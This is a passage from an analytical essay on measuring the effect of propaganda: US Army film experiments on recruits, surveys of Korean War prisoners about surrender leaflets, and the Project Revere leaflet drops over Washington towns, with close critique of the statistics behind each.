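The film's effect on general attitudes to the British fell somewhere between its effects on opinions and on motivation. When the researchers asked whether the British were doing all they could to help win the war, the film group was 7 points more favourable, and on several similar items it was 2 or 3 points more favourable. Lowery and De Fleur call these differences negligible, although 7 points is above their own threshold of 6. It is probably fairer to call the 7-point difference a small effect, about an eighth the size of the film's effect on knowledge of the scattered planes.

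The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, reported in June 1949 that the results were consistent for all the orientation films. Knowledge rose a good deal, opinions moved less, and motivation moved little or not at all. The effect shrank at each step from delivery toward action, much as it did in the example of the invented leaflet. Experiments in which an AI asks people for signatures and donations have found the same contrast.

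The films may still have had a small effect on willingness. The researchers could not reliably have detected a true effect of 3 percentage points, which would be 30,000 men in every million. But the War Department had hoped for a much larger effect from its most expensive orientation material.

Some of the decline comes from how the researchers wrote the questions. They based the fact items and the more specific opinion items on the film's content, but wrote the general items separately to measure what the Army wanted the films to achieve. Evaluators usually find a larger effect when they ask only about what a message covered than when they ask about what its sponsor hoped it would achieve, so some of the gap between 57 points and 3 would appear with almost any film.

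Hovland and his colleagues also suspected that newspapers and newsreels had already persuaded many of the recruits who were open to persuasion before they were drafted. That may be true of attitudes to the British. It is less convincing for willingness to fight, because only 38% of the control group wanted to go overseas, which left plenty of room for that share to rise. Their other suggestion seems stronger: whether a man wants to fight depends on his family, on what people around him expect and on his fear of being killed, and a film about the Royal Air Force changes none of these.

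Nearly all the men believed *The Battle of Britain*. About 65% thought it gave a true picture, 33% thought it essentially true but one-sided at times, and only 2% thought it untrue. About 27% wrote that its purpose was to raise morale or something similar, but they still tended to like it. In separate group interviews, some men had noticed the same German plane going down several times, and some thought genuine footage of Hitler and his staff showed Hollywood actors. Overall, the audience liked and believed the film, but it did not make them any keener to fight, so an audience's approval is poor evidence of a film's effect.

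Men who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than men who thought it was meant to inform. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because suspicious people may respond less to any message. The experiment had a control group that did not see the film, but it did not control for suspicion.

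The films' effects also differed widely by education, which the averages don't show. On a 29-item test of facts from the films, men with only a grade-school education learned about 16% of the items, high-school men 37% and college men 54%. Opinion change did not rise steadily with education, and on some items the less educated men changed more.

A later experiment in the same book shows how much an average can hide. In 1945 the Army wanted soldiers to expect a long war against Japan, and the researchers tested two radio talks on 24 platoons, 625 men in all. One talk gave only the arguments for a long war, while the other also raised and answered the opposing arguments. The share of men expecting the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59% with the one-sided talk and from 38% to 59% with the two-sided one. It fell from 36% to 34% in the control group, so the effects relative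 to that group were 24 and 23 percentage points.

The two talks looked equally effective until the researchers separated the men by their prior beliefs. Among men who had expected a shorter war, 36% raised their estimates after the one-sided talk and 48% after the two-sided one. Among men who already expected a long war, the figures were 52% and 23%. These are large changes, but only in a forecast, which a recruit could revise without giving anything up.

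### The sleeper effect

To find out how long the effects of *The Battle of Britain* lasted, the researchers questioned some companies one week after the film and others nine weeks after. The short-delay comparison had 450 men in three film companies and 450 in three control companies. The long-delay comparison had 250 men in two film companies and 250 in two control companies. The researchers questioned different men at each delay instead of following the same men over time.

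The film's effect on factual knowledge, measured by a ten-item quiz, was about half as large after nine weeks as after one. But on the 15 opinion items, the effect shrank over the same period on about a third and grew on more than half. The researchers called this delayed increase in persuasion the "sleeper effect". One of their explanations was that men had at first discounted the film because they distrusted its source, and then forgot the source sooner than the content.

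The evidence for this was thin. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, pointed out that the increase appeared in only a subset of the items, and that the researchers had no rule for predicting which ones. Even if the delay made no difference, chance would make some effects larger at nine weeks and others smaller, and might well produce a split of about, say, eight items against five. Some of the individual increases were statistically significant, but a few significant results are easier to find among 15 comparisons. The safer conclusion is that opinions did not fade at the same rate as memory of the facts that were supposed to support them.

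Hovland and Weiss tested the explanation about sources on history students at Yale. They gave the students identical articles but attributed them to either trusted or distrusted sources. For example, they attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students learned about the same amount either way. Immediately afterwards, opinions had moved towards the article in a net 23% of cases with a trusted source and under 7% with a distrusted one. In this and similar experiments, the gap narrowed over the following weeks, mainly because the trusted sources' effect shrank. The students could still name the distrusted sources, so Hovland and Weiss dropped the idea that people forget who told them something and proposed instead that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the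 content.

A sleeper effect in the original sense requires persuasion to rise over time, not just a gap to narrow. Gillig and Greenwald argued that researchers had shifted from the first definition to the second, and that no laboratory study had found a statistically reliable rise. They ran seven experiments with 656 people and found none either, although they had enough subjects to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. About three quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on their shelves presented the effect as established.

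The sleeper effect exists, but only under rather special conditions. In 17 experiments reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) found it when people noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards that the message was unreliable, and then immediately rated how far they trusted the communicator. They concluded that the warning and the arguments have opposite effects at first, and that the warning's effect fades sooner.

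Kumkale and Albarracín later combined 72 sets of data in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004). On average, people who received a message with a reason to distrust it moved towards it over time by 0.08 standard deviations, but people who received no message moved by the same amount. When the reason to distrust the message came after it, and people were able and motivated to think about the message, there was a small but real increase of 0.25 standard deviations.

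The wartime film didn't meet those conditions. Nobody told the men afterwards that *The Battle of Britain* was unreliable, and hardly any of them thought it untrue. The later experiments therefore show that a sleeper effect is possible, but they don't explain what happened to the recruits. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes another kind of sleeper effect. Its title suggests a closer match, since most of the recruits trusted the film, although Capra's film was hardly a weak message. Hovland and his colleagues had noticed in their own data that men already inclined towards an opinion were the most likely to hold it nine weeks later.

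### A hall full of recruits and a soldier in combat

Because the recruits had to watch the film, the experiment reliably measured its effect on people who saw it, but the results are less useful for predicting the effect of a campaign where people can walk out or burn the leaflet. The large gains in knowledge would probably be smaller if people could choose whether to watch. Compulsory viewing also makes the film's failure to raise motivation look worse, because it can't be explained by lack of exposure, which caused many leaflets to fail.

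The recruits also already supported the film-makers' cause. After Pearl Harbor they had no loyalty to Hitler to overcome, and 60% of the control group already thought unconditional surrender was important. The control group had been exposed to propaganda too, through the same newspapers, newsreels and Army training, so the experiment measured only what one film added. The film's failure doesn't show that surrender leaflets failed too, because cut-off soldiers urgently needed the instructions on the leaflets, while recruits didn't need the facts in the film, such as where the British parked their aircraft.

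The biggest gap in the experiments is that they measured stated willingness, not conduct. A recruit who ticked a box for overseas service committed himself to nothing, because the Army would send him wherever it liked. A man who would rather have stayed in the United States might still fight well alongside comrades he cared about, if Shils and Janowitz were right about the German army. Lowery and De Fleur note that Hovland and his colleagues assumed attitudes and action were regularly related, which later researchers found much harder to accept.

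Anonymity made it difficult to follow individuals, but the researchers had assigned the film by company, so they could have compared companies on figures the Army already collected, such as absences without leave or requests to transfer to combat units. With only a handful of companies in each group, this would have detected only a large effect. Someone overseas might have seen how the men fought, but Hovland and colleagues found controlled experiments much less feasible there, and the section's staff mostly went back to surveys.

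## Prisoner surveys in the Korean War

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the US Army already knew how to test propaganda with a control group, but in Korea it went back to questioning prisoners. It gave much of the work to the Operations Research Office (ORO), a research group at Johns Hopkins University that reported its findings during the war. Jacobson calls this the first systematic attempt to evaluate psychological warfare during a war, which somewhat overlooks the officers who polled German prisoners every month in 1944.

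The American-led UN forces dropped their first leaflets three days after the invasion. The leaflets offered surrender passes and good treatment, and some attacked Communism. Estimates of the total dropped during the war vary. The Army's report gives 1.4 billion, according to *Propaganda for the World; Propaganda for the Enemy* (Process). *Psywar Leaflets from the Korean War* (ARSOF History) gives about 2.2 billion, and Chung's *Leaflets, and the Nature of the Korean War as Psychological Warfare* gives more than 2.5 billion.

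Many of the leaflets were not meant for enemy soldiers. In January 1951 George Pettee of ORO broke them down by target, and Friedman reproduces his figures in *Korean War Named PSYOP Campaigns*. They add up to about 167 million leaflets, 61% for enemy troops and 26% for friendly or liberated areas. Pettee's colleague William Daugherty analysed the texts and doubted that the effort had been highly successful, but an analysis of the texts can't show how many soldiers ignored them.

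### Why did you surrender?

In September and October 1950, ORO investigators questioned 438 North Korean prisoners, using both interviews and written questionnaires. Kilchoon Kim and E. A. Johnson, who led the study, asked whether the men believed the leaflets, whether they thought Americans were stupid, and why they had surrendered. Jacobson gives the results for prisoners who had to choose a reason from a list:

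| Reason for surrendering | Share of prisoners |
|---|---|
| Read UN leaflets | 55% |
| Ordered by UN and South Korean forces | 17% |
| Too many comrades killed | 9% |
| Left behind by North Korean forces | 7% |
| Too little ammunition | 0% |
| Other reasons | 3% |
| No answer | 9% |

When prisoners could answer in their own words, only about 10% mentioned the leaflets. Almost half said they disliked Communism, and about 35% blamed low morale or the conditions of combat. Jacobson's notes leave it unclear whether this open question belonged to Kim and Johnson's study or to an ORO report on broadcasts that came out two days later. If it belonged to the ORO report, some of the difference may be because the two studies questioned different men.

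Even so, the list could have produced much of the 45-point gap by itself. It left out general low morale and dislike of Communism, which was the most common reason in the open answers. A man who was simply sick of the war had to pick "other reasons" or whatever came nearest. Anyone who had read a UN leaflet could truthfully pick "Read UN leaflets", whether or not it had influenced him, and an American interviewer would be glad to hear that answer.

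The open question had its own biases. An American interviewer would also be glad to hear that a North Korean disliked Communism, so courtesy bias may have moved from one answer to another. People who answer in their own words often give only their main reason, so a prisoner could leave out a leaflet that had helped him. The 10% figure is therefore probably too low for how many men the leaflets helped, but it could be too low or too high for how many would have fought on without the leaflets.

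Kim and Johnson doubted the 55% figure. They thought the prisoners were generally honest about their age, rank and training, but that their reasons for surrendering called for "considerable skepticism", because the list forced a simple answer to a complicated question. They estimated that leaflets had caused about 30% of the surrenders, but conceded that, with a sampling error of 15%, leaflets might account for as little as 10% of all the prisoners taken.

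Taking 15 points from 30% leaves 15%, not 10%. The investigators may have switched from a percentage of surrenders to a percentage of all prisoners. If two thirds of the prisoners had given themselves up, 15% of the surrenders would be 10% of the prisoners. The 15-point sampling error must also allow for something besides chance, since the usual margin around 30% for 438 men chosen at random is a little over 4 points. Jacobson reports no calculation behind the step from 55% to 30%, which looks like a judgement by the investigators, though probably a sensible one. The 30% falls in the middle of the undocumented 25–35% for German prisoners, but this agreement is no reassurance because neither estimate had a control group behind it.

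### Prisoners as critics

Prisoners were more useful on subjects they knew well. In the ORO interviews, 82% of the men questioned said they feared air attack more than any other weapon, compared with 7% for artillery, 2.6% for tanks and 1.6% for infantry. This supported the psywar staff's plan to write more about UN airpower. Prisoners also reported what their officers had told them about surrender, for instance that the Americans would burn them alive or skin them. In response, the staff put more emphasis on good treatment.

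From March 1951 the Army regularly tested its propaganda on panels of prisoners. The historian Katy Doll writes in Process that interrogators brought leaflets, ideally from the past four months, and asked the prisoners which ones they had seen and what they thought of them. For new leaflets, an artist came too and redrew the pictures on the spot. The prisoners criticised the colours, the weapons, the uniforms and the American idea of how Koreans and Chinese lived. They often couldn't tell which nationality a figure was supposed to be. Interrogators also learned that many soldiers didn't recognise the hammer and sickle or the UN symbol.

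Albert Brauer, who ran the Eighth Army's leaflet production for most of 1951, later estimated that about 70% of leaflets prepared in Korea had this kind of weakness to some degree. His estimate makes it harder to believe that leaflets caused most surrenders, although a soldier can still understand a promise of food and safety printed under a badly drawn picture.

The psywar staff stressed that the interviews were voluntary, but they often spoke to prisoners whom military intelligence had just finished interrogating. Doll argues that any exchange between a prisoner and his captors was inherently coercive. This matters less when a prisoner says that an officer in a drawing has the wrong cap, which the artist can check, than when he explains why he surrendered, which nobody can check. (Even criticism can be a courtesy: when an interrogator asks for faults, finding some is the polite thing to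 do.)

The stakes for prisoners also rose during the war, as they had to decide whether to go home. At the end of the war, 14,704 Chinese prisoners refused repatriation, more than two thirds of the Chinese prisoners in Jacobson's count. A man who hoped to stay out of China had good reason to tell the Americans that their message had persuaded him. He may have meant it, but his answer alone could not show whether he did.

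### How the Army got from a third to 90%

Most of the Army's own figures from field interrogations were far higher than Kim and Johnson's. The figures below come from Jacobson, except General Mark Clark's, taken from Psywarrior's history of the First Loudspeaker and Leaflet Company. Clark was the UN commander, and Brigadier General Robert McClure was the Army's chief of psychological warfare.

| Figure | Share of whom | Claim | Source or audience |
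|---|---|---|---|
| 68% of Chinese, 65% of North Koreans | Apparently all prisoners questioned | Psywar influenced them | McClure to senior Army leaders, early in the war |
| About a third | All 170,000 prisoners | Psywar led to their capture | Public briefing, December 1951 |
| 90% of Chinese, 77% of North Koreans | Voluntary surrenders, 1951 | They surrendered partly because of psywar | McClure to the Army's comptroller, March 1952 |
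| Over 65% | All prisoners | Psywar directly influenced them | Clark, 1952 |
| About 50% | "Captured prisoners", summer 1952 | Psywar influenced them | Army psywar summary |
| 72% | Voluntary surrenders, summer 1952 | Psywar influenced them "to some extent" | The same summary |
| 85.6% of Chinese, 68.5% of North Koreans | Voluntary surrenders, 1952–53 | Psywar influenced their decision | Eighth Army data |

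Most of these figures could be accurate at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that the UN held 1,000 prisoners, of whom 400 gave themselves up and 600 were captured by force. If 360 of the 400 say that leaflets played some part in their decision, and 140 of the 600 say that leaflets influenced them, then leaflets influenced 90% of the voluntary surrenders and 50% of all prisoners. If only 40 of the 400 would have fought on without a leaflet, leaflets caused 10% of the surrenders and brought in 4% of the prisoners. An officer who wants a high figure can count any influence at all and include only the men who gave themselves up.

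The summer 1952 figures show how little "influenced" means. If "captured prisoners" means men whom the UN took by force, half the men who never chose to surrender also said psywar had influenced them. If it means all prisoners, some of the influenced men must have been taken by force unless at least 69% of the prisoners had surrendered voluntarily. Propaganda might have made such men fight less hard, which would have pleased the Army, but it didn't make them surrender.

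Jacobson thinks the Army was more careful in public than in private, and the table partly supports this. McClure quoted 90% to the comptroller, who managed the Army's money, while the figure given to the public was about a third. But Clark's public claim was as strong as any McClure made to his superiors, and McClure used the lower figure when he spoke to officers at the Army War College in February 1953. The speakers' choice of figure may have depended more on what they wanted from their listeners than on whether those listeners were military or civilian.

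Jacobson thinks "about a third" probably came from ORO's assessments. If so, the public briefing, McClure's lecture and his magazine interview repeat one rough estimate rather than providing separate evidence, and they omit the warning that the true figure might be 10%. A US document described in The Korea Times' *US, N. Korea sowed seeds of doubt* (2012) goes further and presents "one out of three" as an actual count.

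### The soldiers nobody interviewed

One ORO survey improved on asking prisoners for their reasons by comparing men who had seen leaflets with men who had not. It covered 1,006 prisoners taken in the winter of 1950–51, 768 of them North Korean and 238 Chinese. About half had seen leaflets. In that group, four men had surrendered for every five the UN had captured, compared with two for every five among the rest.

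About 44% of the prisoners who had seen a leaflet had surrendered, compared with 29% of those who had not seen one. This comparison did not require prisoners to explain their own motives. But the survey left out soldiers who had gone on fighting, whether or not they had seen a leaflet, so the two groups only resemble the treatment and control groups of an experiment. Surveys of Iraqi prisoners after the Gulf War had the same gap.

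The table describes three invented armies, each with 1,000 readers and 1,000 non-readers who were alike before the leaflets fell. In each army, the ratios among prisoners exactly match those ORO found.

| Invented army | Readers: surrendered | Readers: captured | Non-readers: surrendered | Non-readers: captured | Surrenders due to the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 | 100 | None |
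| B | 80 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 more |
| C | 20 | 25 | 40 | 100 | 20 fewer |

In army A, 4% of the readers and 4% of the non-readers surrender, so the leaflet has caused no surrenders. The readers look more willing to surrender only because the enemy captures half as many of them. This could happen if leaflets piled up around units that held the same ground for weeks. The enemy might overrun such units less often, but a man who wanted to surrender could still slip across at night. In army B the leaflet doubles surrenders, and in army C it halves them. An interrogator who met only the prisoners could not tell which army they came from.

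(The even split between readers and non-readers in the survey doesn't rule out army A. If 61% of the soldiers had seen a leaflet, the same rates of surrender and capture would give equal numbers of reader and non-reader prisoners.)

Army B is the right picture if capture was equally likely for readers and non-readers. The captured men would then serve as a control group, showing how common leaflet reading was among soldiers who had not surrendered. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they compare smoking rates among people with and without a disease. Dividing 4/5 by 1/2.5 gives 2, so readers would have surrendered at twice the rate of non-readers.

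Of about 503 readers in the survey, roughly 224 had surrendered. On that assumption, half of them, 112, would not have done so without a leaflet. That is 30% of all the surrenders in the survey and 11% of the prisoners, close to Kim and Johnson's 30% and 10%. The match is weak evidence for the estimate, which depends entirely on an assumption about capture that nobody checked, and Kim and Johnson were judging different prisoners by a different method.

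Jacobson cites these figures to show that leaflets worked particularly well on fleeing or routed formations, but in a rout many of the men who surrendered on seeing a leaflet would have been captured within days anyway. In those cases the leaflet would spare lives on both sides by turning captures into surrenders, but it would add few prisoners. In addition, a prisoner who wanted to look cooperative could claim both that he had surrendered willingly and that he had read the leaflets. Enough such men would make leaflets and surrender appear linked even if they were not.

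To tell army A from army B, ORO needed to know how many of the soldiers still fighting had seen leaflets. It might have made a rough estimate from bodies and abandoned positions, or by checking whether units that had received many leaflets had fewer men captured.

### A front that moved and then stopped

The UN took about 171,000 prisoners, over 90% of them in the first year. UN troops captured few North Koreans while the North Korean army was driving south towards Pusan. Then they landed behind it at Inchon on 15 September 1950, and in October alone they took almost 100,000 prisoners. They captured most of the Chinese prisoners, about 15,500, between April and June 1951, when the Chinese offensives failed. After that the front hardly moved for two years.

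The Korea Times reports that more than 600 million leaflets had been dropped by mid-September 1951. Even on the lowest estimate for the whole war, more than half were dropped after that. There were fewer than 4,000 leaflets per prisoner up to that point and more than 45,000 afterwards. Anyone who judged leaflets by the number of prisoners would have to conclude that they had almost stopped working, even though the Army by then had better-equipped psychological warfare units and was testing its draft leaflets.

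Colonel Kenneth Hansen, the psychological warfare chief at the Far East Command, offered the simpler explanation that surrender had become "virtually impossible". A soldier in a dug-in line had to get away from his own side and reach the other without either shooting him. In October 1950, the same confounding had made the leaflets look more effective than they were, because they fell on an army that was short of food and ammunition and had UN troops behind it.

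Timing also limits how far the surveys' results can be generalised. Kim and Johnson questioned men during the North Korean collapse. Since most North Korean prisoners were captured in those few months, there is some justification for applying their estimate to North Koreans in general, but not to the Chinese, who had yet to enter the war in force. The high percentages from 1952 and 1953 describe the few men who managed to surrender when it was very hard to do so, which means that even 85.6% of them is a small number. These men were probably also unusually determined.

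The psywar staff were partly to blame for this. They first measured success by the number of leaflets dropped and scripts broadcast. Captain Herbert Avedon, who commanded a leaflet company, dismissed this as a measure of effort. The staff turned to prisoners because combat commanders wanted something they could count, but prisoners then stopped coming in.

McClure objected that the main purpose had always been to build dissent behind enemy lines, not to take prisoners. Jacobson goes further and argues that the true value of psywar lay in distraction, since enemy officers who lectured their men about leaflets had less time for fighting. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, which could not detect such an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was large. Jacobson admits that the effect is difficult, if not impossible, to quantify, and officers in both Communist armies would have spent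 a good deal of time on political lectures even without the leaflets.

### A last push for men who were ready

In a 1952 report and a 1954 journal article, T. G. Andrews, Lessing Kahn and their ORO colleagues argued that psychological warfare could have an effect, but only in combination with things like hunger and bombing. In their view, it mainly triggered surrender among men who were already disposed to it. This explanation fits much of the evidence above.

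If they were right, there is no single answer to whether leaflets or guns deserved the credit. Suppose that out of every 1,000 well-fed men in a quiet sector, one surrenders, with or without a leaflet. Out of 1,000 hungry men under bombardment, 40 surrender without a leaflet and 80 with one. Of those 80, 40 (50%) would not have surrendered without the leaflet, and 79 (99%) would not have surrendered without the hunger and bombardment. The shares add up to 149% because 40 men needed both and are counted twice. A commander can decide whether to add leaflets to the bombardment without dividing the credit, because he only needs to know how many more men would surrender, which is 40 in this example.

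Among the best battlefield examples is a surrender in June 1951, when about thirty enemy soldiers blocking an American regiment gave up after a loudspeaker team asked them to. Lerner called this kind of response responsive action. According to Friedman, the First Loudspeaker and Leaflet Company claimed 3,688 prisoners as a direct result of 14,756 broadcasts. But the company didn't report how many men surrendered in similar places where nobody broadcast. Its total is also one short of exactly one prisoner for every four broadcasts. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have used a rule of thumb instead of counting.

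Andrews and Kahn's conclusion is plausible, but prisoner interviews can hardly disprove it, because almost any man who surrendered seems in hindsight to have been disposed to do so. A test would have to measure his disposition separately from his surrender, for example by how long he had gone without food or how many men his unit had lost.

Even then, the leaflets may have had no effect. Hungry, frightened men might already have been thinking about surrender, and for that reason picked up leaflets, kept the passes and remembered the promises. The hungriest prisoners would then report the most leaflets and give them the most credit, just as they would if the leaflets had led them to surrender. The two explanations differ only in what hungry men would do without leaflets. ORO could question hungry prisoners who had never seen a leaflet, but it could not tell how many others like them were still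 fighting.

An experiment could have separated the explanations. A B-29 dropped 720,000 leaflets, in 32 bombs of 22,500 each, and the psywar staff had some say in where they went. They could have paired similar enemy regiments, matching badly battered ones with each other and fresh ones with each other, and tossed a coin to decide which regiment in each pair got the leaflets. If Andrews and Kahn were right, the leaflets would have brought in extra prisoners from the battered regiments and hardly any from the fresh ones. If the leaflets did nothing, there would have been no consistent difference between the regiments that got them and those that didn't, whether battered or fresh.

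This would have been harder than showing a film to recruits. Leaflets drift and regiments move, and intelligence officers might have known only roughly where each regiment was. The staff would also have needed many pairs, because one local attack could produce more prisoners than any leaflet. The best time was the autumn of 1950, when surrenders were common enough to compare, but ORO's first reports on the leaflets didn't appear until January 1951.

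## Project Revere's leaflet drops over American towns

While the Army questioned prisoners in Korea, the US Air Force paid for experiments with leaflets at home. From 1951 to 1953, a team of sociologists at the University of Washington, led by Stuart Dodd, dropped leaflets on American towns and recorded who learned the message and who did what it asked. They called the programme Project Revere, after Paul Revere, who rode in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming. By then the Air Force had dropped over two billion leaflets with very little firm knowledge of their effect, according to a later article by Dodd quoted in Friedman's *Project Revere*.

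The Air Force spent about a third of a million dollars on the project, a huge sum for sociologists at the time. Melvin De Fleur, one of the project's sociologists, later wrote a textbook with Lowery that ranks Revere among the milestones of communication research. He was therefore partly judging his own work, but the textbook includes enough of the numbers for readers to check it.

In the first large trial, in July 1951, an Air Force plane dropped 55,000 bright yellow postcards over Salt Lake City, half at night and half twelve hours later. The cards asked people what they would do if the leaflet were warning them of an atomic attack that day, and invited them to mail back their answers free of charge. A secret mark showed where each card had fallen. Friedman reports that 3,940 cards came back, about 7%, and that the hour of the drop made no appreciable difference. The trial tested only one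 density of leaflets, so it could not show whether dropping twice as many would have worked any better.

### Eight towns and eight doses

The team chose eight small towns in western Washington State, with 1,015 to 1,800 people each. The towns had similar climates and depended on timber and farming, and none was a suburb. The researchers randomly assigned each town a different number of leaflets per person, doubling from one leaflet for every four people up to 32 for each person. They persuaded the local newspapers and radio stations to say nothing.

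The planes dropped all the leaflets at noon on a Wednesday. The leaflet warned that one enemy bomber could knock out radios, telephones and newspapers, and that leaflets might then have to carry official instructions. It asked readers to pass on spare copies and to post back an attached card. That Saturday, interviewers called at every other house and asked what the leaflet had said. Two judges independently decided whether each answer showed that the person knew the message.

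| Town | Leaflets per person | Leaflets dropped | Knew the message | Knew the message, fitted curve | Posted the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orting | 1/4 | 325 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.5% |
| Sequim | 1/2 | 548 | 37.4% | 34.0% | 4.8% |
| Poulsbo | 1 | 1,306 | 30.1% | 42.9% | 5.9% |
| Oak Harbor | 2 | 2,950 | 44.1% | 51.7% | 9.2% |
| Ferndale | 4 | 4,060 | 63.4% | 60.6% | 14.8% |
| Arlington | 8 | 14,400 | 71.8% | 69.4% | 24.0% |
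| Darrington | 16 | 16,832 | 82.4% | 78.3% | 21.8% |
| McCleary | 32 | 37,600 | 87.9% | 87.1% | 23.0% |

Project Revere had no control town without leaflets, but it hardly needed one. Without the drops, nobody could have posted a card, and hardly anyone could have known what the leaflet said. The researchers could therefore credit the leaflets with every card, whereas armies could not credit theirs with every surrender, because some soldiers might have surrendered anyway.

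Dividing the share of people who posted a card by the share who knew the message gives a persuasion rate of about 14% in Orting and 26% in McCleary, assuming the people who knew the message were the people it reached. These figures are rough because the share who posted a card is based on the whole town, while the share who knew the message is based on the people interviewed. Orting also had only one card for every four residents, so at most a quarter of them could have posted one.

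### The curve of diminishing returns

Dodd's team borrowed its formula from nineteenth-century psychology. Gustav Fechner had proposed that a sensation grows by equal steps each time the stimulus is multiplied by the same amount, so that doubling a stimulus does not double the sensation. The sociologists guessed that a town would respond to leaflets in the same way:

p = a log₂ r + b

Here p is the percentage of people who respond and r is the number of leaflets per person. Log₂ r is the number of doublings it takes to get from one leaflet per person to r, so it is 2 for four leaflets per person and −2 for one leaflet for every four people. The constant a is the number of percentage points each doubling adds to p, and b is the value of p at one leaflet per person.

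The formula assumes that every doubling of leaflets per person adds the same amount, a, to the response. A town's expected response is therefore the response in the town with the fewest leaflets plus i × a, where i is the number of doublings between them. The published curve for knowledge gives a ≈ 8.8 and b ≈ 42.9. At four leaflets per person, the expected response is 42.9 + 2 × 8.8, or about 60.6% when a is taken to another decimal place. For the cards, a is about 3.0 and b about 9.4.

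In a town of 1,000 people, going from one leaflet per person to two takes 1,000 more leaflets and informs about 88 more people. Going from 16 to 32 also informs about 88 more, but takes 16,000 more leaflets. Otto Larsen, who wrote up the test for the Air Force in 1954, concluded that four to eight leaflets per person was the most efficient dose. But each extra leaflet informs fewer additional people than the one before, at every dose, so the best place to stop depends on what a leaflet costs, the risk to the aircrew and the value of informing one more person.

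The curve fits the knowledge figures reasonably well, although Poulsbo fell almost 13 points below it, and fewer people knew the message there than in Sequim, which had half the dose. With only one town at each dose, nobody can tell how much of a town's result is due to the leaflets and how much to the town. In Arlington, for example, a volunteer civil defence group decided to make the test a success and got as many neighbours as possible to post their cards.

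Lowery and De Fleur treat Arlington as the only town where the curve doesn't fit card returns well, but the statistical test they report decisively rejects the curve, and Arlington isn't the only reason. Poulsbo and Oak Harbor each fell more than 3 points short of it, which is a large gap for a complete count of cards in towns of over 1,300 people. Card returns also seem to level off. Doubling the dose from 16 to 32 leaflets per person raised knowledge by 5.5 points but card returns by only 1.2. Above some density, more leaflets may inform more people without getting many more of them to act.

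The constants differed between the project's pilot and its main test. In the pilot, which used a different civil defence leaflet in four similar towns, 18% knew the message at one leaflet per person, 32% at four and 55% at sixteen. In the main test, the figures were 30%, 63% and 82% at the same doses. The pilot figures seem to be for the end of the first day rather than the third, but Friedman reports that about 80% of the spread was over by the end of the first day, so timing explains only part of the gap. The finding that each extra leaflet does less than the one before is much better supported than any particular number on the curve.

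### Passing on the message

Many people who knew the message had got it from someone else. In the four towns with the fewest leaflets, 62.9% of those who knew it had learned it through other people, compared with 47.8% in the four towns with the most. Even so, more people learned it this way in the heavily leafleted towns, because so many more residents there knew the message.

Lowery and De Fleur reproduce a count of 424 exchanges, and in 338 of them one person simply handed another a leaflet. This helps explain why Larsen reported that only about 6% of people heard the message by word of mouth. People passed on leaflets far more readily than they repeated the message. In its early trials, the team had repeatedly failed to get people to spread a spoken message at all.

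Children were more likely than adults to know the message, and adults in large families were more likely to know it than those in small ones. Children picked up leaflets, gave them to friends and took them home. Of the 285 adults in the count who were handed a leaflet, half got it from a family member. In Salt Lake City, one nine-year-old gathered about 50 leaflets and sold them for a penny each.

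The project's report advised the Air Force to design leaflets that would tempt children to pick them up and carry them to adults, on the grounds that authorities who punish people for having leaflets are less strict with children. The drops on American towns provided no evidence of such leniency, because children in Washington State risked nothing by picking up a leaflet. Following the advice would also have put the risk of punishment on children, who were the least able to judge it.

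The team had to offer a reward to study the spoken message. In July 1951 interviewers in the town of Issaquah posed as agents of a coffee company and taught 17% of households a slogan, "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold!" They promised a free pound of coffee to every household that knew it when they came back. A plane then dropped 30,000 leaflets to tell everyone about the offer. When the interviewers returned two or three days later, 84% of the people they questioned knew a recognisable version of the slogan.

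Even a six-word slogan got shorter as it passed from person to person. People often dropped the name of the coffee but kept "good as gold". Some changed it to "better than gold" or "pure gold", and one person gave a rival brand's slogan instead. Lowery and De Fleur conclude that accurate communication requires direct contact with the leaflet. That seems right for exact instructions, such as how to surrender safely. But there is little evidence about long chains, since only eight of the 92 chains the team traced had more than three stages.

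The slogan test also showed that people at home can misremember where they learned six words, even within days. Several said they had heard the slogan on the radio or seen it in a newspaper or on television, and one remembered reading it on a coffee can, but it had not appeared in any of these places. A prisoner's recollection of which leaflet he saw, and when, therefore calls for a good deal of caution too.

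### A postcard and a surrender

Project Revere solved problems that wartime evaluators had been unable to solve. The researchers knew how many leaflets had fallen on how many people. They avoided selection on the outcome because they could interview people who had ignored the leaflet as well as those who had obeyed it. They also counted what people did instead of asking what they intended to do, which had not been done in the film experiments.

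But posting a free card took only a few minutes and harmed nobody, and still only about a quarter of the people in McCleary who knew the message did it. A soldier who acts on a surrender leaflet may be shot by either side. The results from the eight towns don't show how steeply the response falls as the act becomes more dangerous, so the card rates can't be used to estimate surrender rates. The knowledge curve is somewhat more useful to an army, though a soldier under orders to destroy leaflets is also less likely to pick one up.

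The leaflets also invited citizens to help their own country, whereas a surrender leaflet asks a soldier to stop fighting for his. The team learned how much this mattered by trying four appeals in four matched communities: "earn a dollar", help civil defence, help scientific research or be a modern Paul Revere. The patriotic appeal brought in the most returns, although the dollar appeal had the highest rate of compliance. An enemy leaflet can offer a soldier safety or food, but it has to work against his patriotism.

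One of the project's trials came closer to a costly act. In 1952 the team dropped 28,000 leaflets on Monroe, a town of 1,556 people, asking them to give blood. Appeals on behalf of servicemen did better than appeals to store blood for later personal use. Friedman reports 344 responses but no count of people who actually gave blood, which is the number that would have shown whether leaflets could move people to do something unpleasant. (Experiments in which AI systems ask for signatures and donations also observe real acts, but mostly cheap ones.)

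Larsen wrote that he was confident of the findings for eight small towns in 1953, but that nobody knew how far they applied elsewhere. The team had planned to repeat the work in Japan, Korea, Spain and North Africa, but the plans changed when the Air Force reorganised its research on psychological warfare. The Air Force would have learned much more from testing even an easy act on people with less reason to trust the sender than from testing another town in Washington.

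### Hidden sponsors and unwitting subjects

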